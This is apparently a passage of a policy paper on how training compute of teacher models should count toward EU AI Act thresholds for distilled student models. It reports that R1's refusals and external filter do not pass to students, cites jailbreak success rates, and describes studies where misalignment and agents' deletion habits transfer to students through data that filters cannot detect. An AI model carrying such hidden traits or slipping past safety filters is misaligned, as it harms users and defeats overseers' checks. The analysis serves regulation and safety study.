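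Of the tests above, GPQA is the closest to the abilities that worry regulators most, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because its questions cover biology and chemistry. R1's student scored 13 points higher than the ordinary assistant on GPQA, compared with 54 points higher on AIME 2024. In the table, the six students' GPQA scores also rise fairly steadily with the size of the base model. These results would fit with scientific knowledge coming mostly from pre-training and passing less easily through reasoning traces.

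The GPQA gain from training on R1's data is an unreliable guide to how much dangerous ability a student can inherit, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test and the data weren't designed to teach laboratory work. A student trained on a teacher's chemistry solutions might gain much more. The obvious check is to give the student the same dangerous-capability tests as the teacher.

### Refusals and safeguards

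Safeguards pass on much less reliably than ability does, and R1 shows why. Much of its protection lies outside the model. DeepSeek's online service compares each request with a list of keywords and has V3 review any conversation that matches. *DeepSeek-R1* reports how often R1 gave unsafe answers with and without this filter:

| Questions | R1 alone | R1 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects | 25.2% | 8.5% |
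| Similar questions with prompts designed to defeat safeguards | 85.9% | 4.3% |

The filter isn't in R1's weights. Anyone who runs a student of R1 has to build a new one.

R1's internal safeguards also had little chance of passing to its students. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmless answers only in its second round of reinforcement learning, after it had collected the students' reasoning samples. The students' other samples may include some refusals. The students had no reinforcement learning, and five of the six started from models with no refusal training. DeepSeek's safety report gives scores for R1 and V3 but not for the six students.

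A developer could deliberately teach the student to refuse harmful requests, but would have to include such requests in the training prompts and keep the teacher's refusals in the training data. Models trained by imitation already copied style well in 2023, and refusing a request is partly a matter of style.

The loss of safeguards is a better argument for inherited status than the transfer of ability. If a student keeps much of its teacher's skill but loses most of its safeguards, the teacher's safety assessment is weak evidence about the student, which needs its own assessment. But this argument doesn't depend on how much compute the teacher used. It also applies to students of R1, which is below the EU's upper threshold.

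### Hidden traits

Students can also acquire traits that nobody meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy then showed a much stronger preference for owls.

Misalignment, a broad tendency toward harmful behavior, passed from teacher to student in the same way. A misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the examples that were correct and looked harmless. A student trained on them still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Neither the researchers nor other language models could find the trait in the data, so filtering is unlikely to remove it.

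The effect disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If two models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

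Later work suggests that teacher and student don't always need to share a base model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on the work of AI agents that tended to delete things. Students with 8 billion parameters chose deletion 35.5% of the time on average, up from 1.2% before training, although separate training runs ranged from 9% to 60%. The habit also passed between models of different sizes, which can't have started from the same weights, but the increase was only 13 to 15 percentage points. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing on a liking for New York City or Stalin between unrelated model families through normal-looking text, which can carry faint hints that a list of numbers can't.

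*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), however, attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning may be less of a risk when developers train all of a student's weights, as in pre-training with soft labels. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results for the GPT models in the original experiments.

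If a shared base model does matter, the students most at risk of picking up hidden traits are those that share a base with their teacher, not those with the most teacher compute. DeepSeek's V3 and its R1 teacher both came from V3-Base, so a hidden trait could have passed between them, although counting the teacher adds only about 5% to V3's published cost. A trait could also pass from an original model to a pruned version that learns from it. R1's six released students were built on Qwen and Llama base models, so they should be less exposed. A regulator concerned about such traits would want to know which base model the teacher and student each started from, and how the teacher performed in behavioural tests.

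### Putting a number on the teacher's contribution

How much compute a teacher saves depends heavily on what the developer would have done without one. This complicates the natural compromise between counting all of a teacher's compute and counting none, which is to apply a discount, such as Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold reduction in the thresholds.

One alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning. Alibaba's run on its 8-billion-parameter model took 17,920 GPU-hours, or 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips were H100s working at peak speed throughout. Pre-training the model on all 36 trillion tokens in Alibaba's dataset would have taken 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning used less than 4% as much compute. The resulting model didn't quite match the distilled one, but even five times as much reinforcement learning would have added less than a fifth to the model's total compute.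 By this measure, the teacher's contribution would hardly ever take a student across a threshold.

The other alternative is more pre-training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had more than twice the pre-training compute of the 32-billion-parameter version but scored almost the same on AIME 2024, 18.9% compared with 18.8%. The smaller base model scored 72.6% after training on R1's samples. Matching that gain through pre-training would take far more than a doubling of compute, but the two Instruct scores are too close together to estimate how much more.

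So, depending on the measure, the same distillation could justify adding a few per cent to a student's compute total or multiplying it many times over. A legislature could pick one of these measures, but its choice would be a convention, and there is no particular reason to prefer a fixed factor of ten.

The evidence is clearer about the two extremes, counting all of the teacher's compute or none of it. Counting all of it adds nearly the same amount to R1's weakest and strongest students, and the Apple experiments suggest that it overstates every student. Counting none of it treats R1's student and its base model as practically identical, although the student is far better at mathematics. Leaving the teacher out is probably the smaller mistake when calculating a total, because the resulting number has a clear meaning. But it discards good evidence about which models to examine. That evidence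 is mostly in the teacher's test results and only indirectly in its compute.

One experiment could do a lot to settle this. Researchers would take four teachers and base models of several sizes. Two teachers would be equally capable but differ about tenfold in training compute, and the other two would have equal compute but differ in ability. All four would answer the same prompts, and researchers would train a separate copy of each base model on each teacher's answers. They would train another copy of each base model without a teacher, using the best available reinforcement learning. They would then test all the models for dangerous capabilities and refusals as well as mathematics.

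A developer-wide count currently lacks support, but it would gain some if the students of the two equally capable teachers differed in line with their teachers' compute. The Apple results suggest that they wouldn't, at least for loss on ordinary text. The copies trained without a teacher would show how much extra training it takes to catch up with the students. If that amount were similar across model sizes and tests, a regulator could use it to set a defensible discount. Fine-tuning the students would be cheap, and most of the cost would be in the reinforcement learning.

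## When the teacher belongs to someone else

A company that distils its own model can look up how much compute the teacher took to train. If another organisation owns the teacher, the student's developer may have to guess the figure, may not want to admit using the teacher, or may not know that the student had one. These cases are the basis for the objection that a company cannot report a compute figure it does not have.

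The objection has less force against most of the rules than it first appears. A student-only count needs no information about any teacher. The other three rules need the following:

| Teacher | Generation-inclusive count | Developer-wide count | Inherited status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, published training figures | The developer's own forward passes | The developer's own forward passes | A status anyone can calculate |
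| Closed, used with permission through an API | An estimate of the seller's forward passes | The same estimate, plus the teacher's training if the owner is a partner | A status only the owner or a regulator can confirm |
| Closed, used against its terms | The same estimate, and an admission | The same estimate, and an admission | The same status, and an admission |
| Teacher text picked up unknowingly | Nothing if the text is public | Nothing if the text was free | The status of teachers the developer can't identify |

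None of these entries is the training compute of an unrelated company's closed model. Casper and colleagues count a teacher's training compute only if the teacher's owner is a formal partner, who can supply the figure. A rule that passes a teacher's regulatory status on to its student requires knowing only whether the teacher has that status. A rule that added the training compute of every teacher would require the full figure, and the EU's rule would do this if the Commission simply deleted its exemption for parent models.

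### Open-weight teachers and their licences

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens it was trained on unless the developer discloses the number. DeepSeek and Meta have published token counts for many of their models, so outsiders can estimate the training compute of R1 or Llama 3.3 fairly well.

EU law doesn't guarantee that a teacher's training compute is documented. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to record this figure and give it to the AI Office on request, but the European Commission says that models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they present systemic risk. An open teacher below 10^25 FLOP may therefore have no official compute figure. This matters little for a rule under which a student inherits its teacher's regulated status, because a teacher with that status isn't exempt. It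 would be a bigger problem for a rule that added every teacher's compute to the student's total.

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use it without restrictions, apart from requirements to credit the developer or share derivatives on comparable terms. A company that publishes its weights but forbids others to train models on the model's outputs would probably fail this test, and would then have to document its compute.

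Open licences also differ on whether developers have to name a student's teacher. Since version 3.1, Meta's Llama licence has allowed developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. If a student contains none of R1's weights, its developer probably doesn't have to mention R1.

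### Seventeen teachers in one dataset

Public datasets can have many teachers. A pool of 17 models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4, one of the 17, also rated them. Erben and colleagues describe how AllenAI trained Tülu 405B using a pipeline based on UltraFeedback. In this pipeline, a pool of outside models answers each prompt, a strong model such as GPT-4o grades the answers, and the developer pairs a more useful answer with a less useful one. Training then moves the student towards the first and away from the second.

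It is unclear which of these models count as teachers. The model that wrote the worse answer provided only an example of what the student should avoid. A grader may write few or none of the answers, but its judgements determine the direction of every update. A rule that counts only models whose text the student imitates could leave out the grader, which may be the strongest model involved.

Uncertainty also grows with the number of teachers. Suppose a developer assigns each of the 17 models a 95% chance of being below a threshold. If its errors are independent, it can be only 42% confident that all 17 are below it (0.95^17 ≈ 0.42).

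A minimum share of training data, one of the limits on inheritance discussed earlier, would instead make inheritance too narrow. If the 17 models contributed equally, each would have written about 6% of the answers. With a 10% minimum, none would count as a teacher, even if all 17 were regulated and the student learned from nothing else in that stage of training. The regulator would have to apply the minimum to the combined share of all the regulated teachers.

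### Estimating a closed teacher from outside

When a developer pays for API access to a closed teacher, someone still has to find out whether that teacher is above the threshold. The most obvious method is to estimate its training compute from leaks and press reports.

GPT-4 shows how little one good clue can settle. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. They also say that leading training runs usually last two to four months, and that chips typically achieve between 20% and 60% of their peak speed when training language models. The European Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second for an A100 in one of its examples. Two months at 20% gives

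25,000 × 3 × 10^14 × 5.2 million seconds × 0.2 ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP,

and four months at 60% gives 4.7 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips but nothing else about the run couldn't say which side of the EU's upper threshold it fell on.

Even a detailed technical paper may not give outsiders enough information to estimate a teacher's compute accurately. Epoch AI's first estimate of the compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was about a hundred times higher than the one based on the batch size DeepSeek later disclosed. Outsiders could also infer a teacher's compute from its benchmark scores, as regulators might do for students, but the estimate would be too high if the teacher had itself learned from a stronger model.

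Few outsiders could honestly claim that their compute estimate for a closed model is within the 30% margin that the European Commission accepts. But a rule based on the teacher's status can tolerate a much larger error. If estimates are accurate to within a factor of three, only teachers with estimates between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP are in doubt. That range still includes many models a developer might want as a teacher, and for those, somebody has to ask the owner.

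### Working backwards from the price

Casper and colleagues suggest using the market value of compute to estimate how much an API query used. This method can be tested on DeepSeek's R1 because the model's size is public. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million output tokens and assumed its chips rented for $2 an hour, so $2.20 buys 1.1 chip-hours. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for H100s, a chip performs about 2 × 10^18 operations in that time, or 2 × 10^12 per token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the estimate implies a model with around 980 billion active parameters.

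R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so the estimate is 26 times too high. This is because the price includes a margin and other costs, and chips usually run far below their peak speed when they generate text. The same calculation for OpenAI's o1, at $60 per million tokens, gives about 27 trillion active parameters, which is implausible.

An error of this size seldom matters for generation compute, but it does matter for the teacher's training compute. A developer who estimates the teacher's size from its price still has to guess how many tokens it was trained on. Multiplying two bad guesses gives a figure too unreliable for legal purposes.

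The separate cost threshold that Casper and colleagues propose avoids this guesswork, because the buyer knows what it paid. It would catch a $20 million purchase of traces but miss a student that learned a lot from $10,000 worth.

### Default values and declarations of status

When a teacher's compute is unknown, a regulator could instead use a fixed number, as the Commission already does for companies that modify a model without knowing its compute. It could assume 10^25 FLOP for a teacher with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other. The invented student used 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training and data generation combined. Its total would be 1.13 × 10^25 if its teacher had systemic risk and 1.4 × 10^24 if not. Every student of a teacher with systemic risk would exceed the EU's upper threshold, however small the student was, so it would in effect inherit its teacher's status.

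The regulator could also presume that every undisclosed teacher is above the threshold. Such presumptions work well when they fall on the party with the information, because that party can escape them by disclosing it. Here the presumption would fall on the student's developer, while the teacher's owner has the information. An owner that wants to sell the teacher's outputs as training data would have a reason to disclose, but one that sees the student as a competitor might prefer not to.

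Requiring the owner to state whether its model is above the threshold would be more direct. The answer would reveal very little, and the EU already has most of the necessary procedures. Providers have to notify the European Commission when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, and Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The Commission's default for modifiers also assumes that a company can find out whether a model has this status even when its compute is secret.

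The list would omit a model that its owner offers only outside the EU, even though another company could use that model as a teacher and sell the student in the EU. The list also shows a model's current status, which may have changed since the student learned from it.

The student's developer could also name the teacher and let the regulator obtain its training compute. For most teachers on the EU market, the AI Office can request the technical documentation, which has to include that figure. The teacher's owner doesn't have to share it with the student's developer or any other customer or competitor. This seems the best option for permitted use, because each company reports only what it already knows.

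### What the EU asks about synthetic data

The EU already requires many developers to name their teacher models. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider must say whether it created synthetic data to train its model, or had someone else create it. This requirement covers training directly on another model's outputs, and the Commission expressly mentions distillation and feedback from AI models during reinforcement learning. If the teacher is on the market, the provider must name it and link to the teacher's own summary. For other teachers, including the provider's own unreleased models, the provider gives more general information.

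The template has no field for any model's compute, and the teacher's linked summary wouldn't supply it either. Providers report the amount of text they trained on in one of three bands: less than a billion tokens, a billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000. The template also has no field for how much text each teacher supplied, so the summary for a student that learned from a thousand traces could look much like the summary for one that learned from a trillion tokens.

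Teachers can also drop out of the summary altogether, depending on how the developer got the data:

- For datasets that a third party compiled and published, the provider must name only the "large" ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all its public data of that type. If a model trains on 4 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff is 120 billion. A published set of a million reasoning traces, at 10 billion tokens, is far below it.
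- A provider that buys a ready-made private dataset can describe it in general terms if its existence isn't publicly known. It may have to say that the data are synthetic, but not which model wrote them.
- A company that fine-tunes someone else's model with less than a third of the original compute usually isn't a provider, so it owes no summary. This would exempt new models made in the same way as s1-32B and DeepSeek's six students.

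The last gap is probably the most important, since fine-tuning an existing model on a strong teacher's traces is the cheapest way to distil. By contrast, a new model made like phi-4 would have to name GPT-4o. A provider that publishes synthetic data it generated can leave the generation compute out of its total, but apparently must still name the teacher in the summary.

Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 left out the field for teacher models on the market and put the information in the next field. Blankvoort and colleagues also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had published with phi-4, which scored 9% for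 transparency on synthetic and other data and zero for usefulness. They weren't sure that Microsoft intended it as the official summary, which isn't due until August 2027 for a model of that age.

Disclosure had improved by the time enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covers many more models, but there were still odd gaps. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

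### Accusations of forbidden distillation

Naming a teacher is harder when the developer wasn't allowed to use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (February 2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation takes place within a company or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access and a breach of the owner's terms. Neither definition clearly covers a customer who distils a closed model with the owner's consent.

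The brief describes several methods. A developer can prompt the teacher to write out its reasoning, ask it to criticise and improve another model's reasoning, or have it grade answers and explain the grades. A developer can also train a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and then train the student until the second model can't tell them apart. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people use all of these methods for benign purposes too, which makes abuse hard to detect. It names no offender and gives no figures on how often abuse happens. Its members own many of the most valuable teachers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject as well as a safety one.

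The specific accusations have come mainly from companies and governments. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, a 2025 explainer from the US policy group ARI, says that Microsoft researchers reportedly noticed large flows of data through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and suspected a link to DeepSeek. ARI described distillation by DeepSeek as unconfirmed. DeepSeek says its pre-training data accidentally included answers from OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different stages of training.

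The White House science adviser's claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3 is also an accusation, not a court's finding. Even if true, it doesn't establish how much K3 learned from Fable, and a regulator would still have to test K3 to find out what it can do.

Forbidden distillation can also affect developers who did nothing wrong. If an open-weight model was distilled from a closed teacher in violation of the teacher's terms, everyone who builds on that model depends on a teacher they may not know about.

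### The price of an honest report

A developer that used a teacher model in violation of the model's terms would have to publish the evidence in its own training summary. The European Commission says one purpose of the summary is to let companies see whether others have used their models for distillation.

Suppose that admitting the breach would cost the developer an amount L in damages and lost access, that the regulator can fine it F for a false report, and that it has a probability q of being found out. Honesty costs L. Concealment costs q × (F + L) on average, so it is cheaper whenever

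q < L / (F + L).

For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the largest fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is €30 million. If admitting a breach would also cost €30 million, and a company caught hiding it would pay both amounts, concealment is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above one half. If admitting the breach would cost €3 million, admission is cheaper once the chance of discovery is above one in eleven. Companies also care about their reputation, and some will follow the law anyway, but the calculation shows why higher fines alone may not work.

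Lowering L would help more. A developer could report its teachers to the regulator in confidence, and a legislature could prevent a teacher's owner from using that report in a contract claim. The owner could still sue on its own evidence. One objection is that the state would be helping a developer hide a breach from its victim. That seems acceptable if the report's purpose is to find dangerous models, but the confidentiality conflicts with the Commission's aim of informing the owners of teachers.

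Whistleblowers could also raise q. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees who want to report false compute figures, and the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower rules. These channels may work particularly well against secret distillation, because the people who collected the data know where it came from.

### Detecting distillation

The teacher's owner can look for distillation in its own records. An account that sends millions of varied reasoning problems and never uses the answers in a product looks suspicious. According to ARI, Janet Egan of the think tank CNAS recommended that developers check who their customers are so they can trace this kind of use. But the records only show that someone collected outputs, not that anyone trained a model on them, and the owner is an interested party.

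A regulator that has only the student will find it harder to identify the teacher. Unusually high scores for the declared compute may be a sign that the student had a teacher, but they don't show which one. A student that describes itself as ChatGPT, or writes in the same style, may have learned this from answers that people posted online. Hidden traits pass most reliably between models with the same base, so they would be a poor test for a Qwen model that learned from Claude. A developer can also have a third model rewrite the teacher's text before training, which would probably remove much of the style while keeping the solutions.

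Any test would also need a very low false-positive rate. Suppose a test catches 90% of the students of a given teacher and wrongly flags 5% of other models. A regulator applies it to 200 models, 20 of which learned from that teacher. The test flags 18 of those 20 and nine of the other 180, so a third of the flagged models did not learn from that teacher. If the regulator checks each model against 20 possible teachers and the errors are independent, a model that learned from none of them has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. These rates are hypothetical, but they would be respectable for many kinds of forensic test.

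Pairs like s1 and s1.1, which differ only in which teacher wrote the traces, would be good for measuring the real rates. A test that can't tell them apart is probably detecting something other than the teacher. The test would also have to work on models that had been trained on a lot of a teacher's text from the web, but never deliberately on its outputs.

Until a test passes such trials, resemblance justifies little more than asking for a developer's records. The AI Office can demand those records, and Article 101 allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

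### Dividing the duty

The simplest way to divide the work is to ask each party for what it already knows. The teacher's owner would report its model's training compute to the regulator and make the model's status public. The student's developer would name its teachers, say how it used them and report roughly how many tokens each supplied. Whoever publishes a synthetic dataset would list the models that wrote it, as UltraFeedback does. This last requirement would have to be light, because many datasets come from volunteers and university groups. The regulator would combine the information.

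Nobody would have a duty to identify text the teacher wrote that ends up on web pages, because nobody has the information to do so. Filtering out obvious model-written text is about as much as one can reasonably expect of a developer.

A legislature could also require owners to prevent unauthorised distillation. Owners can see the traffic to their models, and checks on large customers would make copying harder. But owners' terms of service protect them from competition as well as the public from unsafe copies, and the law would enforce both protections. The requirement would also do nothing about open-weight teachers.

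This arrangement would work well for companies that use their own teachers and for honest customers, but badly for companies that conceal their use of a teacher. Whether it is still worth having depends on the regulatory consequences of naming a teacher. If disclosure triggers the full set of systemic-risk duties, the honest company pays for evaluations and security that its dishonest competitor avoids, and the rule may encourage concealment. If disclosure only leads the regulator to test the student, the honest company loses little.

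A stricter rule is easier to justify when the same company owns the teacher and the student. The company has the teacher's compute figures, an auditor can check them against its hardware records, and it has no contract to breach. Among the 2025 models, counting the teacher also made the clearest difference in these cases. The European Commission's guidelines may cover some unreleased teachers directly, because a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it provides to others. Making a student for sale could be such a process, although the Commission decides these questions case by case.

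Open-weight students from companies outside the EU are the hardest for regulators to reach. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of open-source models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from this and from documenting the model's compute, so the AI Office may have no compute figure to check and no one in Europe to ask. The provider must still publish a summary, which would have to name a closed teacher if the provider collected the teacher's outputs itself. Both exemptions would end if the Commission designated the student as a systemic risk, but the Commission would first have to notice the model, most likely from its test results.
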